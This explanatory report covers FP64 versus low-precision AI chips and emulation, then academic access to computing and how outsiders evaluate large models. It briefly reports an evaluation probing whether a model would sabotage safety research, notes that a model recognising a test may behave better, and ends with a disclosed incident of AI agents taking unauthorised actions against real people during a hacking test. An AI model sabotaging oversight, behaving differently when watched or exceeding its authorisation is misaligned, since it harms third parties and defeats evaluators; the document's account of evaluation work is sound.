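AI companies buy most accelerators, and they want chips that are fast at low precision. Nvidia's B200 does about 40 teraflop/s at 64 bits. Its successor, the B300, does about 1.3 teraflop/s, because Nvidia gave the space on the chip to AI arithmetic. Both belong to the Blackwell generation, so which version Equinox and Solstice use matters to the scientists waiting for those machines at Argonne.

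AMD has responded by splitting its range. ADMIN Magazine's *SC25 Highlights* describes the MI455X as the version for AI and the MI430X as the one for 64-bit work. Oak Ridge has chosen the MI430X for Discovery.

#### Why memory-bound programs still need 64-bit arithmetic

If memory already limits most simulations, slower arithmetic might seem harmless. That holds only while the arithmetic stays fast enough to keep up with the memory. The heat calculation does half an operation per byte, so a chip that reads 8 terabytes per second could run it at 4 teraflop/s:

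| Chip | Memory speed, terabytes per second | Speed memory allows, teraflop/s | 64-bit peak, teraflop/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | 8 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 22 | 11 | 33 |
| AMD MI455X | 23.3 | 11.7 | 5 |

On the B300, this program would run at a third of the speed that the memory allows, and on the MI455X at less than half. Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, would run it at full speed. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (*FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems*, 2026) measured 131 pieces of scientific code on an older AMD chip, where memory limited the speed of most of them. They calculate that arithmetic would become the limit for about 50 of them on Rubin and about 100 on the MI455X.

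#### How emulation works

Nvidia builds 64-bit results from low-precision calculations. The usual method, the Ozaki scheme, applies to matrix multiplication. Its newer version replaces each number with the remainders left after dividing it by several small numbers, then multiplies the remainders.

For example, 8 × 9 can be worked out from remainders using the divisors 3, 5 and 7. The remainders of 8 are 2, 3 and 1, and those of 9 are 0, 4 and 2. Multiplying each pair gives 0, 12 and 2, and 12 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The answer must therefore leave remainders of 0, 2 and 2, and the only number below 105 that does is 72. For full 64-bit accuracy with 8-bit integers, the scheme needs 15 or 16 divisors, so it replaces one slow multiplication with 15 or 16 fast ones.

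Świrydowicz and colleagues tested this on three chips. The table shows the speed of emulation relative to each chip's own 64-bit arithmetic. The emulation used 8-bit integers on the first two chips and 8-bit floating-point numbers on the GB300, which contains the B300 generation of GPU.

| Rows and columns in each matrix | AMD MI355X | Nvidia B200 | Nvidia GB300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 4.4 |
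| 4,096 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 28 |
| 16,384 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 58 |

The GB300's gains look very large mainly because its native 64-bit arithmetic is so slow. At the largest size in the table, emulation reaches 64 teraflop/s on the GB300, compared with 131 on the older B200. On the first two chips, emulation is slower for small matrices because splitting and reassembling the numbers takes more time than the multiplication saves.

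#### The objection and the reply

Świrydowicz and colleagues object that few simulations consist of large matrix multiplications. Ten of the eleven applications and benchmarks they examined did not, and they estimate that emulation suits less than 10% of scientific computing. Emulation also needs about three times as much memory for the largest matrices. In *Ozaki scheme*, Lockwood considers this a serious drawback because many simulations are already short of memory.

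All the listed authors work for AMD, which sells chips with native FP64, the alternative to emulation. *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC* (Kampman, 2026) reports that the company made the same case publicly at this year's conference. The 10% appears to be one program in eleven, which isn't a survey of what supercomputers actually run. But some of the measurements favor emulation. Its results were as accurate as ordinary ones in most tests and identical on all three chips, while results from native arithmetic differed between chips. Emulation was inaccurate only when the numbers in a matrix differed enormously in size.

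Satoshi Matsuoka, whose centre runs Fugaku, gives the most ambitious reply. In *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), he argues that programmers can recast many other calculations, including the heat example, as small matrix multiplications. If the remainders stay on the chip, emulation adds little memory traffic, and memory becomes the limit again. He calculates that a B300 could reach about 135 teraflop/s this way.

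Part of this already works. LineShine's programmers made grid calculations up to 4.1 times faster by recasting them for its matrix units, although those units can do 64-bit arithmetic without emulation. Świrydowicz and colleagues measured emulated speeds of up to 88 teraflop/s on the GB300, about two thirds of Matsuoka's limit, but that was for large matrices, where emulation is strongest. For grid calculations, Matsuoka's argument still rests on a model, and he has promised measurements in a later paper. He concedes that one common operation, the three-dimensional Fourier transform, would run five to seven times slower than memory allows.

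Nvidia cites gains in real programs, including a 2.4-fold speed-up of the matrix multiplications in a weather forecasting library, but that example emulates 32-bit arithmetic, so it has little bearing on the dispute. Nvidia's software chooses the settings automatically and returns to native arithmetic when emulation wouldn't help, which should spare users some work.

Emulating 64-bit arithmetic won't spare scientific programmers all the work of adapting to AI hardware. In *The AI era is pulling FP64 hardware away from scientific HPC*, Stefano, a scientific programmer, worries about the effort for teams of one or two people. The hardware also keeps changing. Researchers adapted the Ozaki scheme to AI hardware first with 16-bit numbers and later with 8-bit integers, but *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) points out that Nvidia then cut back integer arithmetic too on the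 B300. Emulation with 8-bit integers on the GB300 never reached the B200's native 64-bit speed.

On the present evidence, a centre that mostly runs simulations would take a big risk by buying only B300s. A national pool can have both kinds of chip, at different sites if necessary, but then it has to send each job to the right kind. Harvard's cluster has GPUs from several generations, and its scheduler can't distinguish a job that needs a new H200 from one that would run just as well on a much older V100.

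## Surveys and publication records: who can build and evaluate large models

Academic AI researchers typically have about four GPUs for an experiment, which is enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one. Public grants can provide much more, but only a few national projects get enough computing time to train a large model. Evaluating a finished model takes far less computing, and two servers can run an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. But if a company keeps its model closed, outsiders need its permission to evaluate it, however much hardware they have.

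### What academics have

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports an April 2024 survey of 50 academics at 35 institutions about the computing they could use for a single project. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Those with better access could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their cluster three out of five or lower, and 41% could not run a job across several servers.

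About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, mostly because owning hardware is cheaper. A server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. The purchase price leaves out electricity and staff, but universities often pay for those from a different budget.

The survey was small and its sample wasn't random. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited people through Twitter, word of mouth and academic Slack channels, and about 60% were PhD students. People frustrated with their GPUs may have been more likely to respond. Even a random sample of 50 would leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points on the 85%. The answers are also more than two years old, and only 10% of respondents had H100s then.

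The same team estimated how long academic hardware would take to train some well-known models by timing a few training steps and multiplying up to a full run. The table shows their best results for Pythia, a family of research models from EleutherAI, each trained on about 300 billion tokens.

| Model | Days on four A100s | Days on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 12 | 3 |
| Pythia-1B | 18 | 4 |
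| Pythia-2.8B | 71 | 15 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 170 | 32 |

With default software settings, the 1-billion-parameter model would have taken 41 days to train on four A100s instead of 18. A group that knows how to save memory can therefore gain as much as one that doubles its GPUs. But even with the best settings, someone who has four GPUs for a few days cannot train a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Computing and citations

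In a larger study, *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted the GPUs reported in published papers. They collected 34,828 papers that eight AI conferences accepted from 2022 to 2024, identified 5,889 about foundation models (large general-purpose models, including language models), and used GPT-4o mini to extract the GPU details. They also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers.

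The median paper used four GPUs and the mean was 46, because a few projects used very large numbers. The number of GPUs was only modestly linked to citations, while total GPU speed was more strongly linked. At the one conference that publishes its rejected papers, rejected papers used slightly less computing on average than accepted ones, but the two groups were very similar.

The GPU figures are incomplete. Only about one paper in six stated how many GPUs it used. Authors gave a number for 288 of the 312 surveyed papers, but GPT-4o mini found a number in only 116. In the 140 cases where Hao and colleagues could compare a paper with its author's answer, 46% of authors reported more GPUs than the paper did. Some had run experiments that they left out of the final version. Projects therefore probably use more computing power than the figure of four GPUs suggests.

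In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 13,921 papers from three language technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. They multiplied the number of GPUs in each paper's largest setup by the chip's peak speed. Among papers with usable figures, the median rose from 91 teraflop/s in 2020 to 1,248 in 2025, equal to the peak speed of four A100s. This result isn't fully independent of Hao and colleagues' because both studies include the three conferences.

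Computing power was much more concentrated than citations. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most GPU power had 84–90% of all GPU power but 27–32% of the citations. About 14.5% of these papers were among the most cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the others. After adjusting for topic, year and team size, Chen and colleagues found that ten times as much GPU power was associated with a rise of 3.5 percentile points in citations. Their statistical model explained less than half a percent more of the variation in citations when they added GPU power.

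These correlations don't show what would happen if a government gave researchers more GPUs. A famous laboratory has more money, better-known authors and more hardware, and any of these could attract citations. Success also brings in grants, which pay for GPUs. When Chen and colleagues also adjusted for the earlier records of authors and institutions, the association shrank from 3.1 points to 2.7, but they couldn't measure every difference between laboratories.

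The weak correlation is equally poor evidence that computing doesn't matter. Both studies mostly cover papers that conferences accepted, and neither covers research that nobody could afford to do, such as an idea a student dropped because it needed 500 GPUs. A paper that tests a closed model over the internet may list no GPUs, although the work depends on a company's data centre. Citations are also a doubtful measure of value, because an expensive experiment showing that a popular method doesn't work may save the field years but attract few citations.

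Computing may not be the main shortage for every researcher. *Resource Democratization* describes an earlier survey of more than 500 AI researchers, who were more concerned about talent and data than about computing. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, reported similar findings, possibly from the same survey. In CSET's findings, academics and industry researchers reported similar hardware use, but academics more often said their needs were growing faster than their access.

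### Who makes the leading models

Academics write most of the papers on foundation models, but companies make nearly all the notable models. About three quarters of the papers that Hao and colleagues collected had a senior author in academia. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models released in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's list. Universities made one alone and five with companies, and other organisations made two.

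Epoch AI chooses models for the list by hand, using criteria such as advancing the state of the art, historical importance and many citations. The first criterion favours whoever has the most computing power. A small model that a university trained to answer a scientific question could be excellent research and never make the list. The 92% figure is good evidence about who builds prominent models, but not about who does useful AI research.

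### What each kind of user can build

Britain publishes one of the clearest scales of computing grants. According to the government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, a first-time user can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours and a small company up to 20,000, to use within three months. Until January 2026, larger teams could apply for 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours. UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity* offered up to 1.4 million hours on Isambard-AI, mainly for AI in science. The call closed in July, according to the government's page *AI Research Resource* (2026).

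The next table combines these limits with the grants and training runs in earlier sections. It assumes H100-class GPUs at 35% utilisation.

| User | Typical public computing, GPU-hours | What it is enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Student | A few hundred | Adapting a small open-weight model |
| University group | 1,000–30,000 | Adapting larger models, or training one with up to about 7 billion parameters |
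| Start-up | 20,000–50,000 | Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model to a new language, at the upper end |
| National institute or consortium | 1–6 million | Training a national model such as ALIA-40B or Apertus |
| Established AI company | Seldom needs any | Frontier training on its own or rented machines, at about 750 million hours for GPT-6 Astra |

**Students** usually depend on someone else's application. The leader of an academic project in UKRI's call had to be a lecturer or above, though ACCESS in the United States accepts graduate students. A few hundred hours go a long way in fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens takes about

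*6 × 7 × 10⁹ × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,*

or between three and four H100-hours.

University groups can train small models from scratch. By Khandelwal and colleagues' measurements, training the 7-billion-parameter Pythia would take about 6,100 H100-hours, which fits within Britain's grant for first-time users. Researchers used Isambard-AI to train a model on historical text for *A Language Model from 1913* (2026).

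Many projects need less than the limits allow. The University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* reports that almost 60 projects used around 100,000 GPU-hours on the first part of Isambard-AI in the first months of 2025. That is an average of about 1,700 GPU-hours per project, or four GPUs for 17 days. The first phase was small, so the average may be higher now.

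In *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, Allen and Taufer (2026) report that America's most research-intensive universities had about 71% of the users of national computing resources and about three quarters of the computing time from 2014 to 2023. Even when access is free, someone must be able to write the proposal and run the jobs. Lecturers with heavy teaching loads and no support staff have less time for both.

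Start-ups can do a lot with open-weight models. Britain's 20,000 GPU-hours would keep about nine GPUs running for three months. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model, as Poro's developers did, would take nearly three times as many GPU-hours. A start-up that wants to serve customers will need commercial computing afterwards, because these grants are short and support research and development.

**National institutes** are the only users in the table who can train a large model on public machines, and they generally need a special arrangement. The 1.4 million GPU-hours in UKRI's call equal 160 GPUs running for a year. That is more than twice what training a model like Apertus-8B takes, but less than a quarter of what the Swiss team used for Apertus-70B.

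Established AI companies have little reason to apply for time on national supercomputers. Even with every hour on Isambard-AI, a company would need nearly 16 years to match the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra.

### Why evaluation needs less computing

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with 6 for training, and a test involves far fewer tokens. Putting a billion tokens through Llama 3.1-405B takes

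*2 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ ≈ 8.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP,*

about one part in 47,000 of what Meta used to train it.

Memory is usually the bigger obstacle. At 8 bits, each parameter takes one byte, so a model with a trillion parameters takes about 1,000 gigabytes. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the model needs two servers. Together they have 1,280 gigabytes, which leaves about 280 for the text the model is processing. Khandelwal and colleagues priced such a server at about $250,000 in September 2024, so two would have cost about $500,000, not including the fast connection between them. Renting all 16 GPUs for a month at €2 per GPU per hour would cost about €23,000.

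The cost of a test depends on how fast the servers produce text. Suppose they manage 5,000 tokens a second by answering many questions at once. A billion tokens would then take 200,000 seconds, or 56 hours:

*56 hours × 16 GPUs × €2 ≈ €1,800.*

At 1,000 tokens a second, the cost would be about €8,900. Speed varies a lot between models because many of the largest use only a small part of their parameters for each token.

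A billion tokens is a lot for simple questions, but not for AI agents, which may work on one task for hours. A test with 200 tasks, five attempts at each and a million tokens per attempt would use the full billion. It would take about 890 GPU-hours at the faster speed, so a British grant for first-time users could cover 11 such tests.

### Answers, internal workings and further training

The easiest way to evaluate a model is to give it questions or tasks and judge the answers. Researchers don't need the model's parameters for this, and they may not need a GPU, because they can send the questions to a company's servers and pay by the token. At $10 per million tokens, a billion would cost $10,000. Much of the necessary software is free, including Inspect from Britain's AI Security Institute. Linåker and colleagues also describe evaluation tools built by volunteer communities such as EleutherAI.

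Researchers need a model's parameters to study its internal workings. They record the numbers that pass between its layers and look for patterns, such as those that appear when the model gives a false answer. They may then change those numbers and see whether the answer changes. This work takes modest computing power, but the records can be huge. A model with 60 layers that passes 7,000 numbers between them, at 16 bits each, produces 840 kilobytes per token. Saving everything for a billion tokens would take 840 terabytes, so researchers usually save a sample.

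A third method is to train the model further and see what changes. An evaluator might fine-tune a model on examples of a dangerous task to find out whether it has a skill it normally refuses to use. Updating every parameter of a trillion-parameter model takes at least 14 terabytes of memory, which means 22 eight-GPU servers instead of two. Evaluators can avoid most of this memory use by freezing the model and training a small set of added parameters, though that may not bring out every skill that updating all the parameters would.

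Public machines are well suited to this work. For *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the philanthropically funded group Geodesic Research used Isambard-AI to study how extra training affects a model. The group said that access granted by the AI Security Institute made the project possible. But it also used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to generate training text and grade answers, so even researchers with time on a national supercomputer may depend on AI companies for part of an experiment.

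### Closed models and government evaluators

For many of the leading models, only the first method is open to outsiders. According to Stanford HAI, companies released 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through paid online access, and developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95. A company can also limit what testers do, change the model or close an account. Outsiders need the company's agreement to test a model before its release or to see its internal workings.

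The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government, has both computing and agreements of this kind. It has a budget of £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in AIRR and the country's programme for very large supercomputers. That figure is the value of the whole programme. AISI doesn't disclose its share or how much of its work runs on these machines.

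The agreements matter more for closed models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes the institute's tests of a preview version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The model acted as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, and the testers watched for attempts to sabotage safety research. They found initial evidence that it wasn't inclined to do this, but they tried only a limited set of situations, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. More GPUs would have let them run more scenarios, but only Anthropic could give them access to the preview.

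AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites public statements by OpenAI and Anthropic about working with both institutes. In July 2026 the institutes jointly assessed the hacking skills of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and concluded that it trailed the leading closed American models. AISI's summary doesn't include what machines the institutes used, but a few rented servers might be enough for a test like this.

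The American national laboratories have much larger machines, but their classified information may be more useful for evaluation. Testers need it to judge whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, and AI companies mostly can't hold it. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has worked with Anthropic on such tests since 2024. A closed model can also run on a public machine, but only if its owner agrees. In 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for laboratory scientists to use.

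### Inference services at computing centres

An inference service keeps a model loaded and lets many people send it questions. This suits evaluation better than a batch queue, where every user would have to wait for two servers to become free and then load a terabyte of parameters. At 5,000 tokens a second, one pair of servers could produce about 158 billion tokens a year, enough for 150 research groups to run a billion-token test each.

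Argonne already offers its users several open-weight models, and SCNet sells access to hosted models by the token. Britain plans to do the same, and the portal where researchers apply for AIRR should later include inference platforms, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*.

Funders can also pay for access to companies' models. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) describes steps by NSF and the Energy Department to let researchers buy this access through their grants. Researchers then get better models than a centre can host, but the company decides how long each version stays available. A centre can keep an old open-weight model for years so others can repeat a test exactly.

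### Does wider access improve scrutiny?

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that research groups without large-scale computing may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims, and that public-interest researchers should be able to test those claims without depending on the companies. Its first point is right about training, because if OpenAI says that a new training method made GPT-6 Astra better, nobody with a public grant can repeat the run. It is less convincing about finished models, which outsiders can often test for a few thousand euros.

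Academic evaluations often test outdated models. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined 18,574 papers that test language models, mostly in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used an Epoch AI index of capabilities to compare the models in each paper with the best one available at the time of the test. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, somewhat more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This lag was growing by about four points a year.

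The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.5 points. Authors careful enough to give a date may also choose newer models, so this lower figure may not apply to the other papers.

Many of the papers tested cheap versions of closed models, such as GPT-4o mini, when the same company offered a better one. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't establish why, but price, habit and slow publication could all contribute. They suggest that funders provide access to current models and require authors to report exactly what they tested. More supercomputer time would probably not solve this problem, and an inference service or a grant for online access would help more.

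Wider access could also spread dangerous abilities. Someone with a public grant could train an open-weight model to stop refusing harmful requests, or build a biology model that helps design a pathogen. If they publish the result, nobody can recall it. Some public programmes make publication more likely. NAIRR, for example, expects teams to release their research products openly, which is good for science but could be a serious mistake for a few projects.

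For small jobs, public machines add little to this risk. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes three to four H100-hours, which anyone can rent for less than €10. The concern is stronger for a project that needs hundreds of thousands of hours, such as a large biology model, because a free grant could replace money that a small group doesn't have. Reviewers also read proposals for those projects most closely.

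### How public centres screen users

Most checks concern who the applicants are and whether their science is good. UKRI requires a project leader with a real connection to an eligible organisation, and expects due diligence on British and foreign partners. Assessors also score how applicants will deal with ethical questions. In UKRI's large call, the assessors were other applicants, each of whom reviewed up to five proposals. They may be good judges of materials science or medicine, but the published rules don't require them to know about the misuse of AI.

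Other systems check less. SCNet mainly checks users' identities, and NAIRR mainly checks their affiliations. These checks make users easier to trace, but a proposal describes only what a team intends to do, and a harmful fine-tuning job looks much like a harmless one in the scheduler.

UKRI and the government can pause a project's access, but the stated reason is to make room for urgent national work. To limit misuse, a centre could ask for a separate safety review of large projects in areas such as biology and hacking, and review them again before the teams publish their models. This would affect few users and leave ordinary fine-tuning alone.

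Approved evaluations can also go wrong. AISI disclosed that during a routine test of hacking skills, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. The testers were government specialists, so identity checks would not have prevented this. A centre that hosts such tests needs to control the agents' internet access, because on an ordinary research cluster they may be able to reach almost anything online.
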